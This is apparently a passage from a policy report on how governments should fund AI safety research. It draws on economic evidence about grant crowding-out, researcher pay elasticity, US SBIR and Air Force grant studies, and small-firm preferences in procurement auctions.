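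The supply of researchers is rarely completely fixed. Economists measure how it responds to pay with an elasticity, e, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1%. A 1% rise in pay therefore comes with a rise of about (1 + e)% in total spending. A share e/(1 + e) of the extra spending buys more research, and the rest raises pay. If e is 0.5, one third of the extra spending buys more research.

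A hypothetical field has 600 researchers who each earn £100,000, for a total of £60 million. A government adds £6 million, or 10%, which would hire 60 more people at the old pay. If the supply of researchers has a pay elasticity of 0.5, average pay instead rises to about £106,600 and the field grows by only 3%, to about 619 researchers. About £3.9 million of the £6 million goes to raises for the existing researchers.

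That £3.9 million has gone to the researchers as higher pay, and a group like Timaeus that was paying well below the going rate might think the rise overdue. But a ministry that wanted more research has bought much less than it expected.

One of the defences of these subsidies that Romer considered is that research also needs equipment, and the supply of equipment is easier to increase than the supply of researchers. He replied that the government should then subsidise the equipment, which made up only 5% to 7% of American university research spending in the 1990s. Computing power is a much bigger expense in much AI research, so this defence is stronger here, and the Alignment Project's cloud credits follow Romer's advice. The credits don't avoid the problem entirely, because a group that would have spent £100,000 on computing anyway can use them and spend that money on salaries instead.

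Another defence is that higher pay eventually attracts more people. Romer doubted that American universities would respond, partly because students had little information about pay and partly because science courses graded more harshly than others. Foreign students responded more. Between 1986 and 1995, the annual number of science and engineering doctorates awarded by American universities rose by about 2,000 for citizens and 4,500 for non-citizens. Romer proposed paying for training, including new graduate fellowships, but the Alignment Project's grants pay salaries and not staff training.

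Recruiting researchers from abroad is faster than training new ones, and Sovereign AI's visa refunds may help British employers do it. But safety research benefits people everywhere, and an evaluator who moves from a safety group in Paris to one in London does not increase the number of evaluators worldwide.

Romer was writing about scientists and engineers across American industry, a group too large to grow quickly by recruiting from elsewhere. AI safety is a small field that can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning, whose researchers can move into it without another doctorate. The elasticity of labour supply in AI safety could therefore be well above 0.5, at least for ordinary research and engineering posts. It is probably lower for people who can lead a project, because they need experience that higher pay does not produce quickly.

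### What a public pound buys

The two effects multiply. Out of each public pound, donors withdraw c, so spending in the field rises by 1 − c. Of that increase, a share e/(1 + e) buys more research. Valued at the old rate of pay, each public pound therefore buys about

(1 − c) × e/(1 + e)

pounds of research. If c is 0.3 and e is 0.5, this is 0.7 × 1/3, or about 23 pence. Another 30 pence replaces private money, and 47 pence raises pay.

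In the last section's example, a £1 million project was worth £5 million to society. If each pound of government spending adds only 23 pence of research, the government has to spend about £4.3 million to get £1 million of extra research. The project is still worth funding, but only just, and one worth £4 million would not be. This is the right comparison for a ministry with a fixed AI safety budget, but it is somewhat too harsh for society as a whole, because researchers benefit from higher pay and donors can spend what they save on other causes.

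The rule assumes all the money goes on pay. If a fifth of the new spending went on computing power at a constant price, a pound would buy about 33 pence of research, provided the computing was as useful as the people. The rule also assumes recruits are as good as existing researchers. If they achieved only 80% as much, the 23 pence would fall to about 19.

The time horizon probably matters most. An elasticity of 0.5 describes a year or two in which few people can retrain. If it rose to 2 over a decade, with c still at 0.3, a pound would buy 47 pence of research. Ten years of steady funding, announced in advance, would give students a reason to enter the field, whereas funders offering a single round of six-month projects mostly compete for people who are already available. The formula is also an approximation for modest increases in spending. A grant that suddenly doubled a small field's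 budget could change who works in it, and the same elasticity might no longer apply.

### Growth for the winner and growth for the field

Suppose a three-year-old group wins £1 million and hires eight people. Five come from other safety groups, one from a university's safety team and two from ordinary software companies. The group has gained eight people, but only two of them are new to the field. The field could grow further if the former employers hire replacements from outside it, but they will be recruiting at the new, higher pay.

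Comparing the winner with unsuccessful applicants can overstate the gain even more. If the five researchers came from groups that lost the same competition, the winner grew by eight people while the losers shrank by five. An evaluator would find a gap of 13, more than six times the field's immediate gain.

Moving researchers between groups can be useful because some groups achieve more with the same people, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Romer accepted that targeted grants could be valuable for this reason if officials could allocate researchers better than the market does, but he added that even the strongest supporters of such programmes hesitated to claim that officials could. Anyone who wants a preference within a fixed budget has to claim something similar. The preference adds no money, so it helps only if the favoured groups do more with the existing money, recruit more people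 from outside safety research or displace less private funding than other groups would.

The recruits' previous jobs matter for the same reason. If they worked on online advertising, safety research gains all of their work. If they ran evaluations inside a developer, it gains only the difference in value between their new work and their old work, which may be negative if they have lost access to unreleased models. If they taught at a university, the field may also lose some of the students they would have trained. A funder could ask grantees where each new employee worked before, which would take little effort and be more informative than a headcount.

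### Choosing among applicants

Officials may also choose badly, because they are spending other people's money and young groups have the shortest records to judge. Outside reviewers reduce this risk somewhat. Donors make mistakes too, and developers choose with their products in mind. A bigger worry is that officials may choose groups that are sure to do well. An official whose superiors want success stories has good reason to fund a famous founder whom donors would have supported anyway. The grantee then does well and the programme looks excellent, even though c is close to 1. Superiors could discourage this by asking what happened to the best rejected applicants.

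Some organisations become better at winning grants than at research. Groups learn from each application how to write the next one, and companies already sell help with European bids. A rule that favours young groups would in principle limit this, because groups eventually grow too old to benefit, but a successful grant-writing team could register a new organisation every five years. ARIA would have let an AI developer do something similar by competing through a new non-profit affiliate. Funders would do better to count how many awards the people in charge have received, and to read the results of their last grant before giving them another.

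Applications also take up the researchers' time that the grants are meant to buy. The Alignment Project's £27 million comes to about £34,000 for each of its 800 or so applications. If every applicant spent that much on applying, the applications would cost as much as the awards, though applicants would spend less because winners also have to do the research. If each first application took ten working days and each of the 101 full proposals another 15, the total would be about 43 years of work, enough to matter in a field with so few experienced people.

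Some of the time spent applying is useful, because a group has to plan its research anyway. A short first stage saves much of the rest, because most applicants then lose a few days instead of several weeks. If reviewers cannot choose between the last few proposals, a funder could pick among them by lottery. That would be quicker than another round of interviews, and the losers would make a fair comparison group for the winners.

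### Dependence on the state

A group that gets most of its income from one ministry has a reason not to criticise that ministry. This is awkward in AI safety, where the government may be a developer's customer, regulator and investor at once. A public funder can also change its plans, as ARIA did, and a new government may care less about the subject.

Crowding out makes this worse. Suppose donors give a group £1 million a year, and the state adds £500,000. If c is 0.3 and all of the loss falls on this group, the donors cut their gifts to £850,000. If the state then withdraws, the group has less than it had before the grant until the donors restore their gifts.

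The best reply is that many young groups already depend on one or two private funders, who can also change their minds and whom the groups may be just as reluctant to offend. A ministry that pays 30% of a group's costs makes it less dependent on any single funder, but if the ministry pays 90%, the group depends on the ministry instead. Capping the public share and giving a year's notice before funding ends would both help, though a cap would exclude the groups that private donors have overlooked.

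### Age as a measure of quality

Age is also a poor guide to which groups deserve money. In the last section's example, three of ten new groups were good. If five of the seven weak ones close within five years, three of the five survivors are good, so a funder picking at random would have a 60% chance of choosing a good group among the older ones, compared with 30% among the new ones. In practice, fewer weak non-profits may close, which would make the difference smaller, but nothing here suggests that a group is better because it is young.

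An age rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute. An official can check a registration date in a minute, whereas judging a group's financial need or independence takes time and invites disputes. Groups can also run down their reserves to look needy. But a group can get a new registration date by founding a new organisation, and a five-year cutoff would treat a group aged four years and eleven months quite differently from one two months older. If the concern is that good groups lack cash, paying them earlier addresses it directly and would also help older groups that are short of cash.

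## Studies of research grants to young and small firms

Governments have given research grants to small companies for decades and kept records of the companies they turned down. These records allow a better test of whether a company's youth matters than anything yet available in AI safety. In the largest programme, run by the United States, small first grants for energy research had large effects, especially on young companies, while much larger second grants had little effect. At the US Air Force, the wording of the call for proposals mattered more than the applicant's age.

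### The American programme

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) in 1982. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a federal agency that spends $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of that money for small businesses. This share does not depend on the quality of that year's proposals. Eleven agencies take part, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce. In the 2022 fiscal year they committed $4.4 billion through SBIR and $662 million through a sister programme for small firms that work with research institutions.

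A first-phase grant pays a firm to show that an idea can work, and winners may then apply for a larger second-phase grant to develop it. Howell (2019) reports in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* that the Energy Department's limits that year were $200,000 for the first phase, which lasts about nine months, and $1.1 million for the second, which lasts two years. The government takes no shares in the firm and leaves it the intellectual property.

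Applicants must be for-profit companies based in the United States, at least 51% American-owned, with fewer than 500 employees. The programme has no age limit, so a 30-year-old company with 400 staff can qualify. FAR.AI, LawZero and Resolution are ineligible because they are non-profits. They could at most join the sister programme as a company's research partner. Apollo Research now has a suitable legal form but would still have to meet the ownership rule.

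The legal authority for both programmes lapsed on 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *House passes 5-year reauthorization to fund small business tech programs* quotes a member of Congress who said that this had frozen nearly $6 billion. That is more than both programmes committed in 2022, so she was probably counting at least a full year's money. On 13 April 2026 President Trump signed a law that renewed them until 30 September 2031. A reserved share of the research budget is therefore a less dependable source of income than it looks, since a group that relied on it and had three months' reserves could not have survived this gap.

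### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Firms that win grants usually do better afterwards than firms that lose, but this is partly because officials try to pick the better firms. A regression discontinuity study reduces this problem by comparing applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) applied this method to the Energy Department's awards and found that a first-phase grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), estimated that a grant raised this chance from 10% to 19%.

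The department ran many small competitions, each on one topic, such as solar-powered desalination. On average, about ten firms applied to each and 1.7 won. Officials ranked the applicants with the help of outside reviewers, without knowing how many a separate office would then decide to fund. If the office funded two awards, the second-ranked firm got $150,000 and the third got nothing, although the third would also have won if the budget had been slightly larger.

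Howell gave the lowest-ranked winner in each competition a rank of 1 and the highest-ranked loser a rank of −1. In simplified form, she then estimated

outcome = τ × award + f(rank) + competition effect + other controls

Here "award" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The function f(rank) adjusts for better-ranked firms doing better even without a grant, and the competition effect adjusts for some topics and years being more attractive to investors. The remaining jump in the outcome at the cutoff, τ, measures the effect of the grant.

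The comparison is fair only if firms on either side of the cutoff were similar beforehand. Howell found no clear jump at the cutoff in firms' age, earlier patents or earlier venture capital. A typical competition had only ten applicants, so two firms ranked next to each other could still differ substantially in quality. But once she accounted for whether a firm had won, its rank predicted almost nothing about its later success, so this is less of a worry than it would be if judges could spot the best firms.

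Howell's data covered 7,436 firms that applied between 1983 and 2013, with rankings from 1995 onwards. More than half of the effect on venture capital appeared within a year of the award. The grant also raised the share of firms that ever sold a product or service from 52% to 63%. Winners produced about 2.7 times as many patents as losers within three years, but this estimate was fragile and fell to about 1.6 when she left out her control variables.

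For the 2019 report, Howell matched some of the firms to census records. First-phase winners had about 19% more employees, 15% more revenue and 11% higher average wages than they would have had without the grant. The firms may have paid their existing staff more or hired more expensive people. Either way, some of the growth in payroll went to higher wages rather than extra staff, as with the safety researchers' pay discussed above.

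### The disappointing second grant

Howell found that the second-phase grant, which was nearly seven times as large as the first, had no consistent effect on venture capital. According to the 2019 report, the second-phase grant roughly doubled patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, but had no clear effect on staff, wages or revenue.

About 37% of first-phase winners, including some of the most promising, never applied for the $1 million second-phase grant. Of these, 19% raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8% of second-phase winners and 9% of unsuccessful applicants. Founders told Howell that the paperwork was not worth the trouble once they had private money. This explains why the second-phase applicants were a weaker group, but it doesn't fully explain why the grant did so little for the firms that received it.

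Howell estimated in her draft that the second grant raised the chance of venture capital by at most 12 percentage points. Spending $1 million on one second-phase grant therefore leads to at most 0.12 extra firms with venture capital. Spending the same amount on first-phase grants reaches six or seven firms and leads to about 0.6 extra firms with venture capital. Howell therefore suggested moving money from the second phase to the first. In 2012 the department spent $111.9 million on second-phase grants, enough to fund about 750 more first-phase grants.

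Those 750 grants would have gone to losing firms, some of which may have had no workable project. This objection is less serious because rank was only weakly linked to success. A better objection is that investors may back a first-phase winner partly because it might win $1 million later. But over half of the firms that raised venture capital within two years never applied for the second phase, so the prospect can't have mattered much in their case.

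More small grants would also mean more applications. Founders and investors told Howell that an application could occupy one or two employees for two months. If each of ten applicants spent three person-months, at $100,000 a year per employee, a competition would cost them $250,000, almost as much as the $255,000 awarded through an average of 1.7 first-phase grants. The chance of a second grant makes applying more worthwhile for firms than the first-phase grants alone would, but a safety funder that copied the small grants would need much shorter application forms.

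### Which firms gained most

Young firms gained most from the first grant. In Howell's draft, it raised the chance of venture capital by 16.8 percentage points for firms under three years old and by 9.2 points for older ones. With a ten-year cutoff, the effects were 13.6 points for younger firms and 4.7 for older ones. Firms no more than two years old produced about ten times as many patents as similar unsuccessful applicants, while the grant had almost no effect on older firms' patenting. In the 2019 report, the effects on growth were also larger for smaller firms, and the effect on patents fell by about 20% with each SBIR award a firm had already won.

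This study is the best evidence for favouring young groups, but all the applicants were small companies. It compares grants to young small firms with grants to older ones, but neither with grants to universities or large developers, so it cannot show whether reserving money for small firms was a good idea.

Venture capitalists also look for young companies, so a grant's effect on venture capital funding is a somewhat unfair test of whether grants help younger firms more. Patents are a better test, though expressing the increase as a multiple can exaggerate the benefit to new firms. A new firm that goes from 0.1 expected patents to 1 has a tenfold increase but gains only 0.9 patents, less than an older firm that goes from 3 to 4.

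Youth may also matter only because young firms are short of money. Howell found that the grants had larger effects when venture capital was scarce and in immature technologies such as solar and wind power, where the effect on venture capital was 18.1 points, compared with 7.2 in established ones such as oil and coal. If the grant works by relieving a shortage of cash, there is no reason to expect a large effect from giving one to a new but rich group such as Resolution.

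Two European studies compared small firms with large ones. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) used a regression discontinuity to study research subsidies in northern Italy. It found no significant increase in investment for firms overall, but small firms raised theirs by roughly the amount of the subsidy. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo and colleagues, 2019) studied British investment subsidies. It used changes in European rules about which areas were eligible, since no single firm controlled those rules. The subsidies created manufacturing jobs in small firms, while large firms took the money without expanding.

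Both results support the suspicion that a large company will accept public money for something it would have done anyway. However, Criscuolo and colleagues studied factories and jobs, and both papers divided firms by size rather than age. The two don't always match, since a family engineering firm can still be small after 60 years and an AI developer can be very large after five.

### Paying for a prototype or certifying quality

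A grant could help a firm raise private money in at least two ways. The firm might spend it on a prototype that shows investors the technology works, or the award itself might reassure investors who trust the government's judgement. If grants helped only in the second way, the government could achieve the same effect by certifying firms without funding them.

Howell argued that the grants helped firms by funding prototypes rather than by certifying the firms to investors. A certificate is useful to investors only if the officials who award it can tell good firms from bad. But among firms with the same result in the grant competition, the higher-ranked ones did no better than the lower-ranked ones. The ranking therefore contained little useful information, and a rational investor who knew this would ignore the award.

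However, investors never saw the rankings and may have trusted the officials' judgement more than it deserved. Howell did not claim to have ruled this out, but nearly all of the about thirty venture capitalists she interviewed said that the grants had no value as certificates. One company she described, Oscilla Power, won a first-phase grant in May 2011 to test parts of a device that generates electricity from ocean waves. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, which its chief executive credited to the test results.

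A third possibility is that a $150,000 grant makes a firm a cheaper investment, however the firm spends the money. If so, the $1 million grant should have attracted more investors than the smaller one, but it did not.

Evidence from Europe more directly separates the effect of certification from the effect of money. In *The causal effects of R&D grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024) studied the SME Instrument, a European Union scheme modelled on the American one. They also compared firms on either side of a funding cutoff. Firms that received money invested more, grew, and were more likely to survive and to raise private capital. Firms that received only an official mark of quality did no better than firms without one. Investors could also have taken the mark as a sign that the firm had missed out on a grant, which may have reduced its value, but these results show little sign of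 a strong certification effect.

A safety group's equivalent of a prototype is a working test, a replication of someone else's result or a first paper. A government that hopes to attract donors should therefore make the first grant large enough for the group to finish something donors can judge. Timaeus's first donations were about the size of a first-phase grant, and the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund grants are also in the right range.

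### Two earlier studies that disagree

Two older studies of the American programme reached different conclusions. Lerner (1999) compared early winners with similar firms that had no award and found that the winners grew faster, but only in places with plenty of venture capital. Wallsten (2000) found that firms cut their own research spending by a dollar for every dollar of grant they received.

Lerner matched firms on observable characteristics. Officials had also read the proposals, so they could have picked firms that were going to grow faster anyway, for reasons his data did not show. If so, the comparison overstates the effect of the grant. Howell's ranking data suggest that officials were not very good at picking such firms, at least in energy, which makes Lerner's result easier to believe.

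Wallsten addressed a different bias, that firms win more grants because they do a lot of research. He predicted how much each firm would win from the amount of money agencies had available for awards, since a single firm has little influence over an agency's budget. After this correction, the grants no longer appeared to add any research. The method can still give wrong results if agencies increase their budgets for a technology at the same time as firms change their own spending on it for other reasons.

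Both studies could be right. A firm might plan to spend $150,000 of its own money on research, win a grant for the same amount, do the same research and use its own money to hire salespeople. Wallsten would find that the grant had completely displaced the firm's own research spending, while Lerner would find that the firm had grown.

Howell did not measure firms' own research spending, so her results do not directly contradict Wallsten's. But the extra patents among very young firms are hard to explain if the grants paid only for research that would have happened anyway. A two-year-old firm often has no research budget to cut when a grant arrives. An organisation with large reserves, such as MIRI, is more like a firm that could cut its own spending. Apart Research, during its emergency appeal, had hardly any money of its own for a grant to displace.

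Grant winners might also have taken investors from losing applicants. Howell reasoned that firms in the same city compete for the same investors, so if this were happening, the estimated effect would be larger when winners and losers were neighbours. The estimated effect was 11.9 percentage points for neighbours and 9.9 for others, a difference that could be due to chance. She could not tell whether winners took money from firms that had never applied, and measuring displacement across a whole industry would need a different kind of study.

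Like Lerner, Howell found larger effects in cities with more venture capital. She called this a puzzle, because she had also found larger effects in years when venture capital was scarce. One possible explanation is that a prototype is useful only if there is someone nearby to show it to. If that is right, a small grant to a safety group far from the main donors might achieve little unless the government also introduced the group to them or was prepared to pay for the next stage itself.

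### Open and specified calls

The Air Force provides the best evidence on how to write a call for proposals. Its traditional SBIR calls asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open calls, in which a firm could propose any technology the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) compares the two types of call.

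The data covered 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms, but the main results come from 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the review process was the same for both kinds of call. The specified awards were worth $150,000 and lasted nine months. The open awards were worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, during which the firm had to write a report and look for a part of the Air Force that wanted its product.

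| Outcome after the award | Effect of winning an open call | Effect of winning a specified call |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital | About +12 points | No clear effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Possibly negative |
| Further SBIR awards | No clear effect | Positive, but weak evidence |

The estimates are imprecise, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of call persisted in many variants of the analysis. This difference is especially striking because the open awards were a third of the size of those from the other calls.

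Open calls attracted somewhat different firms from specified calls. Their applicants were more likely to have venture capital already (9.7%, compared with 2.3%) and tended to be smaller. They were also younger, averaging nine years old compared with twelve, though this difference could be due to chance. Howell and colleagues therefore asked whether open calls worked better only because they drew better applicants.

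In one test, of 507 firms that had applied to a specified call before applying to an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Another test used only the specified calls. It used a computer measure of how much the proposals in each competition differed from one another, on the reasoning that looser calls draw more varied ideas. Winners of looser competitions later produced more patents, and more widely cited ones, than winners of tighter competitions. The effect on venture capital was less robust in both tests, so differences in which firms applied probably did matter for that outcome.

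When Howell and colleagues split the sample at the median age of four, the gains from open calls, in defence contracts and in highly original patents, appeared among the older firms. Many of these were only five or six years old, which would still count as young in most industries. They still concluded that limiting the specified calls to start-ups, without loosening the wording, would be unlikely to produce the same gains.

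They suggest that open calls work because firms know about uses for their technology that officials have not thought of, and because a small award can help a firm win a very large customer. Anduril, a defence start-up founded in 2017, won its first federal contract through an open call in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. No buyer of safety research has a budget close to the Pentagon's. A group that showed the AI Security Institute a new kind of test might hope for a contract worth a few million pounds, so it would have less incentive to invest.

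Howell and colleagues also suggest that the Energy Department's grants did better than the Air Force's specified ones partly because their topics were more open. This is less convincing, because the broad energy topics they quote date from 2022, nine years after Howell's sample ends, and her 2014 draft called the department's competitions "highly specific". Their other explanation, that the Energy Department funded more newcomers, has better support. In 2019 about half of its winners had not won an award in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense.

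### Repeat winners

Officials have long worried about "SBIR mills", firms that rely on a succession of small awards and sell little to anyone else. Seven companies in Howell's energy data had each applied more than 50 times. At the Air Force, about 40% of applicants to specified calls in 2019 had won one of its SBIR awards in the previous three years, while almost all applicants to open calls in 2020 were new. The open calls had existed for only about two years by then, so firms had had little time to build a business around winning them.

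Awards for narrowly specified projects seem to help create firms that rely on repeat awards, since winning one may raise the chance of winning another without leading to other contracts, investment or patents. Learning to answer narrow military calls gives a firm a skill of little use elsewhere. An AI safety group that learned to write proposals for one ministry could have the same problem.

The 2026 law tries to limit the practice. From the 2027 fiscal year, which began this month, each agency must cap the number of proposals a small business may submit, according to the Congressional Research Service. The cap will affect firms that submit dozens of proposals more than those that win two or three awards a year with well-chosen ones.

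The law also allows larger agencies to award up to $30 million to firms that have already won a second-phase grant. This seems at odds with the evidence that second-phase grants achieved much less per dollar than first-phase ones. Howell and colleagues also found no effect from the Air Force's second phase. To receive one of the new awards, a firm must raise an equal sum from new private investors or from government sources outside the programme. That should screen out firms that cannot attract other funding, though some of the rest could probably have raised the whole amount privately.

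### Writing a call for safety research

A narrow call for AI safety proposals might ask for software that detects when a language model is distinguishing a test from ordinary use. An open call might ask applicants to demonstrate any serious problem with AI agents that the government is not yet testing for, and to propose a way to measure it. The Air Force results favour open calls when a funder does not know what it is missing, which is true of most AI safety funders most of the time. A first award could be £40,000 for three months, on condition that the group finds a team in government or at a developer that would use the result. That condition would suit new tests and monitoring tools better than mathematical theory, which may have no user for years.

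Open calls require officials to read many proposals that are of no use to them. They are also the wrong choice when the state already knows what it needs, as the European AI Office does with its tests for chemical and biological risks. The Air Force study counted an award as successful if the firm went on to win other contracts, raise money or obtain patents. FAR.AI could do none of those things and still be worth what the Commission paid, if it delivered exactly the tests ordered. The study is therefore not evidence against buying such tests through a specified contract.

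### Patents, profits and public knowledge

All these studies use measures that suit companies better than AI safety groups. Patents, sales and investment are reasonable signs that a company is succeeding, but a safety group may do the most good by publishing a method that everyone can use for free, which would bring it no patent or revenue. A group that patented the method and charged developers for it would score higher on the SBIR measures, though fewer developers might adopt it.

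The energy studies contain a little evidence about shared knowledge, based on citations from later patents. Howell's draft found that first-phase grants had no effect on citations, which she took as a sign that little knowledge had spread to other firms. Her 2019 report found an increase of about 250% in patents weighted by citations. But that measure rises if a firm produces more patents or if each patent is more useful, so it is hard to say how much other inventors gained.

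The venture capital that followed the energy grants is weak evidence that donations would follow a public grant to a non-profit for safety research. When a grant pays for a successful prototype, an investor can buy shares in a company that has become more valuable. A donor gets no financial return and may give less once a ministry is paying.

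## Studies of procurement preferences

Economists have used auction records to estimate what it costs a government to favour small firms in road building, timber and civil engineering. The records make this possible because they include the losing bids, whereas studies of research grants show only what an award does for a firm. Some of the auction studies found that a preference raised costs by several per cent, and one found a small saving. The result depends largely on how many firms of each kind decide to bid.

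### How a preference changes the bids

In the earlier example of a 10% discount, but with bids ten times as large, a ministry evaluates a young group's £1.05 million bid as if it were £945,000. It therefore chooses that bid over an established firm's £1 million bid and pays £50,000 more. The young group would have won with any bid below about £1.11 million, so the preference could have cost up to about £111,000.

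This assumes that everyone bids as they would have without the preference. But a young group that would have bid £980,000 may now bid £1.05 million, and the ministry then pays £70,000 more for the supplier it would have chosen anyway. The established firm has the opposite incentive, because it now has to bid below £945,000 to win. It has room to do so if it can do the work for £800,000. If it bids £940,000, the ministry saves £60,000.

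A preference also affects who bids, because preparing a bid costs money. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) gives an example in which the government is selling, so it wants a high price. One large firm values the item at anything from 0 to 30, and two small firms value it at anything from 0 to 10. Each must spend 0.75 to learn its value and enter. The small firms expect to lose, so they stay away and the large firm pays nothing. If the government excludes the large firm, both small firms enter and the expected price rises to about 3.3. Society still loses about 9, because the large firm would usually have valued the item more.

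A preference does better than exclusion in this example. If a small firm wins whenever its bid is at least a third of the large firm's, all three firms enter. The expected price rises to about 8.3, and the loss to society is only 4. But with two large firms from the start, their bids alone would have pushed the price up to 10, and a set-aside would have lowered it.

### Road contracts in California

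On road contracts that it funds itself, California subtracts 5% of the lowest large firm's bid from each small firm's bid before comparing the bids. A small firm can be any age, but it must be independent and have fewer than 100 employees and average receipts of at most $10 million a year. The state aims for 25% of its spending to go to small firms.

Marion (2007), in *Are bid preferences benign?*, compared contracts that carry the bid preference for small firms with federally funded contracts, which do not. Costs were 3.8% higher on the contracts with the preference, which Marion attributed to low-cost large firms bidding less often. The loss of efficiency was 3.6% of total costs, or 27 cents for every extra dollar that went to small firms. It would have been about 0.1% if the low-cost large firms had kept bidding.

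Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, found a smaller effect. They used bids on 697 state-funded contracts from 2002 to 2005 to estimate the firms' costs, assuming that each firm bid to maximise its expected profit. They then simulated the auctions with other discounts. In these simulations, the 5% preference raised the state's costs by about 0.5% and increased small firms' share of the work from 12.5% to 15.6%, well short of the target.

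Small firms bid more often with the preference and large firms less often, so the total number of bidders hardly changed. These changes in who bid at least doubled the preference's effect on small firms' chances of winning. For one typical city road repair, an official who overlooked them would calculate that small firms needed a 50% discount to have a 25% chance of winning, and that this discount would raise costs by 0.2%. In the full simulation, which included these changes, a 20% discount was enough and raised costs by 3.2%. The 50% discount drove away so many large firms that costs rose by 7.8%.

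Krasnokutskaya and Seim conclude that a discount of about 15% would meet the state's 25% target and raise total costs by 1.4%, but their detailed results show small firms getting 32% of the work and costs rising by 2.1% at that discount. Interpolation between their figures gives a discount of about 12% to meet the target, with costs rising by about 1.3%. *Selective Entry in Highway Procurement Auctions* suggests that an even smaller discount might be enough, because firms seem to have some idea of their costs before they decide to bid, whereas earlier studies assumed they did not.

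The two main Californian studies disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Krasnokutskaya and Seim object that Marion's federally funded contracts also had a preference, which restricted the choice of subcontractors. Such rules can raise prices. Marion (2009) found in *How Costly Is Affirmative Action?* that after California banned the consideration of race and gender in state contracts, prices on those contracts fell by 5.6% relative to federally funded ones. If the subcontracting rule made the federal contracts more expensive, Marion's 3.8% estimate is too low. But the two kinds of contract also differ in other ways, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

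A government that only wanted to save money would often do better to favour large firms. Krasnokutskaya and Seim studied five typical projects, and in four of them a discount for large firms was the cheapest policy, because an extra large bidder pushed prices down more than an extra small one. The saving was at most 2.2%. A preference for small or young firms therefore usually needs another justification, such as their later growth or independence.

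The state could also help small firms with the cost of bidding, which Krasnokutskaya and Seim put at 2% to 4% of a project's estimated value. They found that payments to small bidders could reach the 25% target more cheaply than a discount, but only if large firms paid a fee to enter. When they required the payments to leave large firms with the same profits as the discount did, the payments cost 10% to 14% more in the three projects where small firms needed help. ARIA subsidised bidding in this way when it paid teams to write full proposals.

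### Set-asides and subsidies in timber sales

The US Forest Service reserves some timber sales, known as set-asides, for firms with no more than 500 employees. Athey and colleagues studied 1,330 sales in California between 1982 and 1989, of which 163 were set-asides. They used only the unrestricted sales to estimate what timber was worth to different firms, then tested their model by predicting the results of the set-asides. The predicted prices and numbers of bidders were within 5% of the actual figures.

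In the model, reserving a sale for small firms lowered the price by about 5% and the economic surplus by 17%. The surplus is the value of the timber to the winner, minus what the firms spent on entering. The average number of small bidders rose from 2.6 to 4.7 when large firms were excluded. Without these extra bidders, the price would have fallen by 30%.

Athey and colleagues then replaced the set-asides with a 6% subsidy for small firms in every sale. A small firm that won with a bid of $106 would pay $100. The table gives the results for all 1,330 sales. Most of these were not set aside, so the differences are smaller than the effects on a single set-aside sale.

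| Policy | Average price | Surplus | Sales won by small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | $98.30 | $119.30 | 53.2% |
| Actual set-asides | $97.70 | $116.60 | 59.6% |
| Set-asides chosen to do least harm | $98.70 | $118.70 | 58.9% |
| 6% subsidy | $101.90 | $119.10 | 59.6% |
| 20% subsidy | $106.40 | $117.60 | 70.8% |

Prices and surplus are per thousand board feet, a measure of timber volume. The 6% subsidy gave small firms as many sales as the set-asides did, with higher prices and almost no loss of surplus. Large firms had to bid more against the subsidised small firms, but they could still win a sale if the timber was worth much more to them, which a set-aside would have prevented. The government could also have avoided most of the harm from set-asides by choosing better which sales to set aside, though it would have needed a statistical model to choose them.

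One defence of set-asides is that they guarantee small firms a certain amount of work. There were so many timber sales that the subsidy almost always gave small firms at least as much timber as set-asides would have. But an agency that buys three safety evaluations a year could easily, by chance, give all three to established firms despite a preference. If it needs at least one new supplier, it may have to reserve a contract.

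Contract size also made a large difference. Without any preference, small firms won 95% of the smallest fifth of sales but only 28% of the largest fifth. This supports dividing a large purchase into several contracts, as the European AI Office did, before considering a preference.

### The case for set-asides in Japan

Japan's set-asides for small and medium-sized firms may have saved the government money. Between 2005 and 2008, the infrastructure ministry awarded about 11,000 civil engineering contracts for nearly $20 billion, and generally reserved those worth less than ¥300 million for these firms. In *Small business set-asides in procurement auctions*, Nakabayashi (2013) estimated that about 40% of these firms would leave the market if the set-asides ended, and that the government's costs would rise.

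A draft paper, Nakabayashi (2010), explains how this could happen. Small firms' production costs were only 1.2% higher than large firms', but their expected profit from entering the same auction was 43% lower. If the government opened the small contracts to everyone, some large firms would move to them. The average number of small firms bidding for each small contract would fall from 7.9 to 4.9, and the number of large firms bidding for each large contract would fall from 8.2 to 4.7.

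Nakabayashi estimates that the set-asides reduced total costs by 0.28%. Without them, the small contracts would become slightly cheaper, because large firms are more efficient, but the large contracts would cost 1.4% more. The draft gives the fall in the price of small contracts as 47%, which must be a misprint for 0.47%, since only the smaller figure fits the total.

A saving of 0.28% is too small to be a strong argument for set-asides by itself. It also depends on assuming that large firms have limited capacity, so that a firm bidding for a small contract cannot also bid for a large one. Nakabayashi accepts that if large firms could expand without their costs rising, inviting only them would always be cheaper. The timber model treated each sale separately, so it could not show large firms competing harder elsewhere after a set-aside excluded them from one sale.

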